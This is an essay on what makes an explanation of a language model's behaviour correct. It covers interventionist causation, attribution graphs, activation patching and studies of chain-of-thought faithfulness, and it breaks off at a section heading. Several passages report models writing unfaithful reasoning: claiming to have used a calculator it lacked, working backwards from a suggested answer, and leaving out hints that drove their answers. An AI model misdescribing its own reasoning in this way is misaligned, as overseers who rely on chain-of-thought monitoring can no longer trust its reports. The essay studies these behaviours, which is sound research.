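# What makes an explanation of a language model's behaviour the correct one

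## How a model produces an answer, and two ways to explain it

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of text, that continues a given passage. People explain a model's answer to a question in two ways: by citing the reasoning it wrote down before answering, or by citing the part of its internal machinery that computed the answer. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, test both kinds of explanation by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. Interventionism, a theory in the philosophy of science, is built on the same idea. It holds that explaining an outcome means showing which changes would have led to a different outcome.

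Language models need explaining because nobody writes their internal mechanisms by hand. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a public introduction to its research, that models learn their own strategies during training, so even their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one could write out a whole model as a single mathematical function and still not have explained its behaviour in a specific context. They call treating "it predicts the next token" or "it multiplies matrices" as a causal explanation the "re-description fallacy".

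### From text to activations and back to text

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and assigns each token a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list for every position in the text. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two components that compute them. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within a single position, and attention layers move information between positions.

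In attention, the network computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" for each token, all of them lists of numbers. The more closely one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the second token's value flows to the first. So in a sentence that mentions Dallas and ends in "is", the position holding "is" can take in information from the position holding "Dallas".

After the last layer, the network turns the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, so a hundred-token answer takes a hundred of them. Nearly all recent language models use this design, called the transformer.

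Within a forward pass, information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Write h(i, l) for the activation at position i after layer l. The network computes h(i, l) from h(1, l−1) through h(i, l−1), the activations one layer below at the same position and earlier ones. In a model with L layers, information can therefore go through at most L steps of processing before it reaches the top. It can return to the bottom only by being output as a token, which becomes input to the next forward pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which proves limits on what a transformer can do without the content of its written reasoning, points out that writing T tokens sends the information through T passes in sequence instead of one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the written text as a form of working memory, which a transformer must use once a task is hard enough.

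*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes the memory that written tokens provide as a bottleneck, because the model must reduce a rich pattern of activations to a single token before that information can re-enter at the first layer. Later positions can also attend to the activations of earlier ones, but only the tokens return to the first layer.

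None of this guarantees that the network uses the text in the way a reader would understand it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* reports that models tend to use written reasoning much as people use language, because they are trained on human text. But *Ceiling of a Task* notes that the architecture does not require the written steps to be faithful or even readable.

### The trace, the circuit and the capital of Texas

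A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. A circuit is a part of the network said to carry out the computation behind a behaviour. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps, similarly distinguishes explicit reasoning, which the model writes out, from implicit reasoning, which happens entirely within the activations. A model may need only implicit reasoning to answer a short question.

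Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might take two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron typically serves many unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a "replacement model", in which 30 million features, units that are easier to interpret, replace the neurons of the MLP layers. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as text about Texas. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. To build an attribution graph for a given prompt, the researchers trace which active features contributed to which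 others, drop those that contributed little, and group the rest by hand according to meaning. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and "capital" features feed a group that promotes naming a capital. The "Texas" features and this group both feed a group that promotes the word "Austin".

This graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it on the original model by suppressing each group of features in turn. Suppressing the "Dallas" group reduced activity in the "Texas" group but barely changed the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model wrote something that was not a capital. They then analysed the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the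 California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use this experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation. A wrong graph would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original model, and here the original model did produce "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld note, however, that the features the researchers manipulated still belong to the substitute model. Lindsey and colleagues also report that the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes.

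Besides the route through Texas, the graph contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so there is a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. Such shortcuts are common. Pan and colleagues report work in which performance on multi-step questions dropped by nearly a factor of three once researchers removed the direct associations between the subject and the answer. One clear example of multi-step reasoning is therefore weak evidence about how often models reason this way.

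In Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas experiment, the model wrote no reasoning. In a hypothetical second run, it first writes "Dallas is in Texas" and then answers "Austin". There are two rival explanations for this answer. A reader would point to the written sentence and say that the model answered "Austin" because it had worked out that Dallas is in Texas. An interpretability researcher would look for the features that linked "Texas" to "Austin".

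With the trace, the network would still need a circuit to produce "Austin" from the written word "Texas", but what the circuit has to do might change. The final forward pass could use attention to fetch "Texas" from the text instead of deriving it from "Dallas". It could also ignore the sentence and derive the state again, or use the shortcut. We can't tell from the sentence which of these happens.

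### What-if questions

The interventionist account states fairly exactly what the trace or the circuit would have to supply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a causal explanation needs a true general relation E = f(C) between a cause variable C and an outcome variable E, where a variable is anything that can take at least two values. It also needs the value C actually had, from which the actual outcome follows. Finally, the relation must give the outcome that would have followed if C had taken a different value. The philosopher James Woodward calls questions about these alternative outcomes "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", or what-if questions for short.

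For the Dallas prompt, let C be the state that the network represents midway and E the answer it gives. The relation maps Texas to "Austin" and California to "Sacramento". C was Texas, so "Austin" follows. The entry for California makes this an explanation rather than a redescription, and the swap experiment tested that entry directly.

A premise can guarantee an outcome without explaining it. The encyclopedia repeats an old example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. We can safely predict this from his taking the pills, but they are irrelevant because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

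It is easy to make the same mistake with networks. Researchers often train a separate classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's activations, and a probe might well recover "Texas" from the Dallas prompt. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples. Successful decoding shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model's answer depends on it. Testing that requires an intervention, which is roughly a change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable.

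The standard requires the dependence to hold only in the circumstances that actually occurred. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, illustrate this with a car that accelerated because the driver pressed the pedal. Pressing the pedal does nothing in a car whose pedal has come loose from the motor, but the explanation is still correct for the car whose pedal worked. Likewise, an account of the Dallas answer can be adequate even if the model handles some other city by rote.

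### Why "Austin" rather than what?

The question "Why did the model answer 'Austin'?" is ambiguous because it leaves the alternative unstated. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) collects philosophical arguments that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, though they often don't name the alternative. In the standard example, a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied that that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed rather than earning an honest living.

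The explanandum, the fact to be explained, therefore has to include its contrast, because different contrasts call for different causes. The suppression experiments in the Dallas case show this. The Texas features explain why the model wrote "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but not why it wrote the name of a capital at all, which the "say a capital" group explains. Nor would the Texas features explain why it wrote "Austin" rather than "Houston", since Houston is also in Texas. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same point with an everyday example. Elizabeth being hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would account for either.

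Miller reports Dennis Temple's objection that contrast adds nothing, because "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a slightly longer fact. Peter Lipton replied that explaining the longer fact would require a complete causal history of P and an account of why Q did not happen, which is more than anyone asking wants to know. He proposed that the answer should instead cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. His reply seems right for language models at least. A complete history of the answer "Austin" would include everything in the network that handles English grammar, and almost all of it would be the same if the answer had been "Sacramento".

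Miller also distinguishes a foil, which is an imagined alternative, from a surrogate, which is an outcome that occurred in another case. One can ask why this prompt yielded "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", or why it yielded "Austin" while the Oakland prompt yielded "Sacramento". Comparing two actual runs is often the practical way to find the difference, and the researchers found the California features this way.

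In disputes about explaining models, people often conflate three facts that need separate explanations, even when they specify contrasts. One is that the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" on this occasion.

If there is a trace, another thing to explain is why the model wrote those steps rather than others. Lindsey and colleagues examined a case that shows how this differs from explaining the answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot work out directly, and told it that someone had got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, and its next step was to multiply that by 5. The attribution graph indicated that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the written steps changed to arrive at the new one. So the suggested answer explains why the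 trace contains 0.8 rather than some other number. But the written 0.8 may still have influenced the final 4, so showing that the model worked backwards to get it does not show that it had no effect on the answer.

The remaining thing to explain is why the model names the right capital for many cities, rather than only for a few famous ones. An attribution graph is poorly suited to explaining this pattern, because researchers build it for one prompt and take that prompt's attention patterns as given. The Oakland graph had the same shape as the Dallas graph, which is encouraging, but it covers only one more prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the search for a mechanism typically starts by establishing exactly what the phenomenon is, which involves studying behaviour carefully, including odd cases and breakdowns.

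Training history may also explain a pattern. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which transformers trained from scratch moved from memorising to general multi-step reasoning sooner when a larger share of the facts in their training data combined other facts. This helps explain a general ability, but not why one prompt produced "Austin" rather than "Sacramento".

Suppose we want to explain why the model gives its answer rather than "Sacramento" in the imagined run where it first writes "Dallas is in Texas". Suppose also that researchers change the written "Texas" to "California" and the answer becomes "Sacramento". They then restore the text and exchange the internal features instead, and the answer again becomes "Sacramento". We could then answer the same what-if question correctly using either the written sentence, in a reader's terms, or the circuit, in terms of the network's internal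 states. Both might also pass stricter tests, such as causal abstraction, which compares a simple causal model with the whole network under matched interventions. If both pass the causal tests, what would make one of them the correct explanation?

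## What counts as an intervention inside a model

To decide whether the written sentence or the circuit caused the answer "Austin", we need to say when one thing causes another. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) gives a minimal condition, labelled M*. Let X and Y be variables and B the background circumstances. X causes Y in B if and only if at least one intervention that changed X from some value, x₁, to another, x₂, would change Y from y₁ to a different value, y₂.

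A stronger version, M**, requires that every intervention in B that changes X from x₁ to x₂ also change Y from y₁ to y₂. M** is harder to satisfy when there are several ways to give X its new value. For example, let X be whether the prompt names Dallas, and let Y be whether the model answers "Austin". Assume the model knows its capitals. Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes the answer, so X causes Y according to M*, but replacing Dallas with Houston doesn't, so X fails M**. If X were instead which city the prompt names, the change from Dallas to Oakland would satisfy both.

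Woodward sees no clear sense in which either version is more correct, but he generally uses M* because M** would make many ordinary causal claims false. The choice of intervention also matters inside a network. "Make the network represent California" could mean copying activations from the Oakland run or activating California features, at any of several strengths, and only some of these might produce "Sacramento".

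Both versions rely on a notion of intervention. In Woodward's account, an intervention on X sets X independently of its usual causes, affects Y only through X, and is not correlated with other causes of Y. Suppose doctors test a drug without a placebo control, and the patients feel better because they know they are being treated. Giving them the pill then affects their recovery by a path that bypasses the drug, so the test isn't an intervention on the drug alone.

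An intervention on a variable should affect the output only through that variable. Researchers can meet this requirement for a network's activations, because they can overwrite any of them with any numbers, and the change can reach the output only through those activations. But explanations are usually about something the activations encode, such as which state Dallas is in. The same activations usually encode other things too, so overwriting them may change several things at once. The intervention would then affect the output partly through things other than the state.

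Millière and Buckner add two refinements. First, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while all other variables stay fixed. Second, when an intervention is meant to show that a network represents something, the change in behaviour should not be explainable as a disturbance that any unfamiliar conditions might cause.

### What each method changes

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, describes how researchers usually measure a component's effect on a network's output. They run the network on an input and record some quantity, such as how much more probability it gives "is" than "are" after "The key". They then run it again with the component set to a different value. The difference between the two results is the component's indirect effect. Mueller and colleagues stress that the choice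 of new value strongly affects which components look important.

**Editing the text.** Researchers can change a word in the reasoning trace and let the network continue from there. In the imagined Dallas run, they would replace "Texas" with "California". This changes the written state, but it also makes the trace false, and in a longer trace the new word may contradict earlier steps. If the network then relies less on the sentence, the edit affects the answer through the contradiction as well as through the written state, and the answer might stay the same even though it would normally have depended on the sentence.

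An ablation removes a component by replacing its activation with a value meant to carry no information about the current input. The simplest choice is zero, but a neuron's usual activation may be far from zero, so later layers may receive a value they never normally receive. Mueller and colleagues consider it more principled to use the component's average activation over many inputs, although an average of very different activations may resemble none of them. Resampling instead uses the component's activation on a randomly chosen input. The component had that value in another run, but perhaps never together with the other activations in this one.

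All of these replacements remove everything the component encodes, whether or not it matters to the question. Ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make "is" less likely relative to "are", but this would reveal little about how the network handles grammatical number in general. Ablation can also miss real causes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes earlier findings that normally inactive backup components can take over when researchers remove another component. The output then barely changes, even if it normally depends on the removed component. Holding the backups fixed, as the definition of a direct cause requires, would reveal the dependence.

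**Activation patching** replaces a component's activation with its activation from a run on a chosen second input. To study grammatical number, researchers might run the network on "The keys" and copy one component's activation into the run on "The key". Because the inputs differ only in number, the patch leaves most other information unchanged. This makes patching more precise than ablation, but it finds only components sensitive to that contrast. If the inputs also differed in topic, the patch would change the topic too.

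Patching part of an activation can create a combination that never occurs naturally. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a component whose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. One input puts the activation at the disc's rightmost point, and another puts it at the topmost point. Combining the first point's horizontal coordinate with the second's vertical coordinate gives a point at distance √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. The same problem arises for any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

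**Adding a direction.** Researchers can also add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to an activation. They often compute the direction by subtracting the average activation for one class of inputs from the average for another. They intend to change the class, but adding the direction also changes anything else that differs on average between the two sets of inputs.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which an intervention gives the expected output by an abnormal route. Three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs of class A activate only unit 1 or unit 2, and those of class B activate none of the units. Adding the average difference between the two classes' activations to one class B activation raises the score from 0 to 0.5, so the network outputs A. But the whole 0.5 comes from unit 3, which neither class naturally activates. Moving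 the altered activation back into the range spanned by natural class A activations removes the effect. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the intervention had worked through the network's normal way of recognising class A.

This case is constructed, but unnatural activations are common in practice. Grant and colleagues found them with three widely used methods. They also note that Lindsey and colleagues multiply feature values by up to 15 in some experiments. An answer like "Sacramento" would be weaker evidence about the normal mechanism if producing it took such a large change.

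An unnatural activation does not always invalidate an experiment. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. Whether an unnatural activation is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A change that has no effect on the output can still mislead researchers about an intermediate layer. It might also alter the output on other prompts, and researchers cannot test them all.

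### The dispute over the "interpretability illusion"

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method that learns which direction in a network's activations to patch to get a given change in output. Makelov and colleagues examined DAS and argued that a patch can produce exactly the right change in output and still lead researchers to misidentify the mechanism.

One simple example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The value h₁ is disconnected because nothing uses it. The value h₂ is dormant because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input. Only h₃ seems to carry x to the output.

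If we run the network on 1 and patch in h₃ from a run on 5, the output changes to 5, as expected. Patching along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally also changes the output to 5. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the disconnected value, h₁, differs between the two inputs, and the patch turns that difference into activity in the dormant value, h₂.

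Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability mainly to attention heads that pass on the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. But DAS found a direction in that MLP that seemed to encode the position. Makelov and colleagues compared this direction with one in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

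The table shows how far each patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. The "disconnected part" of the MLP direction is the part that has no effect on later layers. For the residual stream, it is the part that does not affect the queries of the three attention heads mainly responsible for copying the name.

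| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

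Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part disconnected from the output, while the residual stream direction worked almost as well without its disconnected part. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Training cannot have put information about names into random weights, so finding such a direction in the original layer is poor evidence that training put that information there.

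Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that these directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that a good method should find them. They also showed that a direction Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine can fail the test for illusions. In the copying network, patching along h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of the h₃ direction is a combination of hidden values that cancels out in the output. Without that part, the patch raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original increase.

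Wu and colleagues object that the MLP direction in the GPT-2 experiment hardly works. They judge an explanation by its interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patching experiments in which the network gives the output that a simpler causal model predicts. The MLP direction's IIA was about 4%, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the gap between two scores can halve without changing any answer, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

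Both sides therefore doubt that this MLP holds the position of the name, and researchers who insisted on a high IIA would not have been misled. Makelov and colleagues also reported directions that did change a larger GPT-2 model's answers about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may simply transfer the other prompt's answer, and there is little reason to expect it to work for other facts.

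The disagreement of principle is about what an explanation must do. Wu and colleagues think it must correctly predict the network's behaviour under interventions, and so give control over that behaviour, including on examples that were not used to find the explanation. Makelov and colleagues also want it to identify the route that information takes when nobody intervenes, though they admit that a true mechanistic explanation is hard to define.

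The copying network shows why it is hard. Its output, 2h₂ + h₃, equals (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃. On an ordinary run, h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂ and h₃ all equal x, so the network computes x − x + x. Described this way, h₁ + h₂ carries the input just as h₃ does, and h₁ − h₂ cancels one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that their distinction is artificial in this example. They argue that a similar redescription of a real transformer would have to mix activations from components that appear to do different jobs, such as MLPs and the residual stream.

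I give more weight to the simpler finding that patching the whole MLP in GPT-2 did not move the model towards the wrong name. This result does not depend on how one divides up the activations inside the layer. The layer may contain two signals that cancel, but together they do not explain why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John". To explain that choice, it seems right to require that an intervention act through the route the model normally uses, though someone who only wants to control the model does not need this requirement.

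### When the test changes the mechanism

A patch that activates a dormant pathway makes something look like part of the model's normal mechanism when it isn't. An intervention can also hide a dependence that normally exists. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this when they edited reasoning traces.

Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers. They wrote 256 traces in the model's usual format that differed only in their numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546, and then repeats the sum. They changed one number at a time and checked the next result. If 511 becomes 611, the next sum should be 641 rather than 541. Averaged over the steps, the model gave the result that followed from the edit only 39.3% of the time. Even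 when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original number about half the time.

The edit introduced a detectable mistake as well as a different number, and either could affect the result, so the test doesn't establish that the model often ignores its written steps. The researchers also let the model continue freely after an edit, and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them, carried it through to the answer in 3.3%, added a step that made it harmless in 10%, and gave the correct sum without acknowledging any error in 13.3%.

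For the second addition, Kang and colleagues then patched the edited number's activations at one layer at a time. Only patches at layers 5 to 19 made the model give the edited result most of the time. They suggest that the network can still detect the problem and adjust after a change in earlier layers, while a change in later layers comes after the answer has been determined.

To test this, they recorded attention patterns from 20 other addition problems and imposed them on the edited runs. With patterns from unedited problems, the model gave the result that followed from the edit 73.3% of the time. The rate was 14.7% with patterns from edited problems and 21.1% when no patterns were imposed. So the edit apparently changed how the network used the written number, which is what the experiment was meant to measure.

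Imposing attention patterns is also an intervention, and it combines edited text with attention that the network would not normally give it. The 14.7% result shows that fixing the attention pattern is not enough to produce the increase, but not that the model relies on the written number 73.3% of the time without intervention. The detailed result also concerns one step of an easy task, and most other steps showed the pattern less strongly. Still, it shows that an unchanged answer after a text edit is weak evidence that the original text had no influence.

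### How little M* rules out

In these experiments, the written number satisfies M* whenever editing it changes the next result. The attention pattern also satisfies M*, because changing it without changing the text often changes the result too. Both causal claims are true. In the copying network, even the dormant value h₂ satisfies M*, since setting it to 2 changes the output from 1 to 5. Researchers can set an activation to any value, so almost any activation connected to the output will satisfy M* at some value. Allowing only values that occur naturally would exclude h₂, but not the neuron that detects "dog".

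Adopting M** would not help much. If X is the complete set of activations at one layer, there is only one way to set X to a given value, and the network always computes the same probabilities from that value. Any claim about such an X that passes M* therefore also passes M**. M** mainly excludes claims about coarser variables, such as whether the prompt names Dallas, and people may have good reason to prefer those variables in an explanation.

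Woodward presents M* as a minimal condition and accepts that some claims that meet it explain more than others. In the imagined Dallas run, the city in the prompt, the written word "Texas" and the network's Texas features could all be causes of the model answering "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". These claims can all be true together, so M* alone does not determine which explanation is correct.

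## When a reasoning trace explains the answer

Someone who explains the answer "Austin" by pointing to the written sentence "Dallas is in Texas" is usually making two claims. The first is that the sentence affected the answer, so a different sentence would have led to a different answer. The second is that the model actually used Texas as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin". Researchers use the word "faithful" for both, although either can be true without the other. A trace is causally faithful if it has the effect on the answer described in the explanation. It is descriptively faithful if its account of the computation is true.

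### Causing an answer and describing it

A reasoning trace can affect a model's answer even if it misdescribes how the model worked. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the calculation with the cosine of 23423 again, this time without suggesting an answer. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model had probably guessed. Suppose it then multiplied the guessed number by 5 to get its final answer. The written number would be a cause of the answer, because changing it would change the answer, but the sentence about the calculator would still be false.

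If the model in the Dallas run worked out the state internally, wrote it down, and then worked it out again when it answered, the sentence it wrote would correctly describe how it got to "Austin". But changing "Texas" to "California" in the text would not change the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, report a test that bears on this second possibility. They trained a model to forget the content of one step in its trace, then asked for the answer without letting it write any reasoning. A changed answer suggests that the model had been relying on that content even when it wasn't written out. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This result is only suggestive, because forgetting one step may also damage related knowledge.

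Simple addition provides a clear example of a mismatch between a model's description of its reasoning and its actual computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and reply in one word, and it answered 95. The attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum as "near 92". The other worked out the last digit with a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

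The model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no carrying. An intervention supports their account of the last digit. The same table feature was active when the model predicted the year 1995 in a journal citation, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The graph captures only part of the computation, so it can't rule out carrying somewhere else. Lindsey and colleagues plausibly explain the mismatch by suggesting that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process.

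The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have caused the answer, and the case is evidence only about descriptive faithfulness. If the model had written out the carrying method first, it might well have followed it. Written steps can also match the circuit. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph indicated that the model did take the square root of 64, and the model reached the right result whatever answer the researchers suggested.

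Comparing traces with circuits by hand is slow. Shen, Tan and colleagues automate the comparison in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026). They build two graphs of each trace, one from small circuits traced for each sentence and one from the model's activations as it processes the sentences. They treat a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness, and report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets. But both graphs come from activations, so a close match does not show that the words, as a reader would understand them, accurately describe the circuit.

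### Hints and missing steps

Early tests of faithfulness used hints. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B (recounted in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it pointed to a wrong answer, and accuracy dropped by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their traces. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer directly into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

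These experiments test descriptive faithfulness, specifically whether a trace leaves out something important. Adding the hint changed the answer, so the researchers know that the hint mattered. But they did not change the trace, so their results do not show whether the trace affected the answer.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues changed the trace by cutting it short or corrupting it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 by writing "144 = 12 × 12", and it still answers 12 when that step is deleted. This is evidence about causal faithfulness, or whether the answer depends on the written step. It does not show that the step misdescribed the computation, because the model may have used the same multiplication fact internally.

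A changed answer is also hard to interpret if researchers delete the whole trace, because this removes both the trace's content and the extra computation that comes with producing more tokens. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could produce meaningless filler tokens before answering. To find out whether the content matters, researchers can replace one step with another and predict which answer should follow.

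### Patching the place where a step is written

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this inside the network. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, lookup problems of two to six hops. Each prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the question gives a starting point and the relations to follow from it in order. The names are made-up words, so the models cannot have learned the answers in training. The models must write the result of each hop as a numbered step and then give the answer.

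For each hop, the researchers made a second version of the prompt, changing one fact so that the hop gave a different result. The original prompt also contained the facts needed to continue from that different result, so the researchers could work out in advance which final answer should follow.

They took the residual stream activations from the tokens where the model wrote the changed step, patched them into the same step of the original run at a single layer, and let the model continue. A step passed only if the model then gave the predicted answer. Damage to the network might change the answer in many ways, but it is unlikely to produce the predicted one often.

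With patches at layer 8, 76.9% of Qwen3-4B's steps passed. Patching the same activations into a random position produced the predicted answer 11.3% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never changed the answer. To estimate the highest rate the method could reach, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model write the whole trace again, which produced the predicted answer in 83% of cases. They report that the written steps reached about 96% of this ceiling, although 76.9 is closer to 93% of 83. The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, presumably because later positions had already received the step's information at lower layers.

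The researchers also edited the text of the same steps, replacing one made-up name with the other, and scored the results the same way. Editing the text produced the predicted answer more often in both models.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct, well-formatted original run | 224 of 250 | 120 of 250 |
| Predicted answer after patching | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Predicted answer after text editing | 88.2% | 67.6% |
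| Gap on matched items, in percentage points | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Patching rate from two hops to six | stays within 75–79% | falls from 68.4% to 29.7% |

For Qwen3-4B, 111 steps passed only the text test and 14 passed only the patching test. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for two hops compared with 6.6 for six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on written steps, especially where the reasoning looks most fluent. They say its scores should be treated as upper bounds.

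A model that relied on the written step could still fail the patching test. Both tests require the same predicted answer, so patching is stricter only because it changes less. Replacing a word changes the activations at that position in every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves the lower layers as they were, and later positions can still read the original name from them. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch may also transfer only part of a name.

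The supposed ceiling of 83%, which text editing exceeded, also suggests that the patches are incomplete. The answers to these problems depend entirely on the facts in the prompt, so fully exchanging a fact should produce the predicted answer nearly every time the model can solve the changed problem.

The wide gap on easy problems also does not show that text editing is misleading there. Qwen3-4B's patching rate hardly varied with the number of hops, so the gap must narrow as hops increase mostly because the text-editing rate falls. Perhaps the model followed an edited step more reliably when it had fewer steps left to get wrong, while patching missed a similar share of cases throughout.

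Editing the text of a reasoning trace could still overstate how much the answer depends on it. In the original run, the model might carry a result forward internally and not need the name written in the trace. If an edit makes the written name disagree with the internal result, the answer may follow the text anyway. Patching has the same weakness, because it leaves copies of the result at other positions in place.

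Patching is therefore better evidence that the answer depends on information stored at a particular place in the network, while text editing is more direct evidence that the answer depends on what the model wrote, provided the model does not treat the edit as a mistake. In the addition experiment by Kang and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B usually corrected the mistake, so text-editing scores can be too low as well as too high. For the lookup problems, 76.9% looks more like an underestimate of causal faithfulness than a correction of an inflated estimate.

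The fall from 68.4% to 29.7% in Qwen3-1.7B is harder to dismiss, since the same method gave a steady rate in the larger model. It suggests that a weaker model can write correct steps on longer problems while relying on them less. However, the smaller model had far fewer usable runs, and two models from one family are too few to establish a general effect of size. We also can't infer much about other tasks from lookup problems, because they leave a model little choice of method. A written step is therefore more likely to be necessary in them than in recalling a familiar fact like the capital of Texas.

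### Consistency and shared concepts

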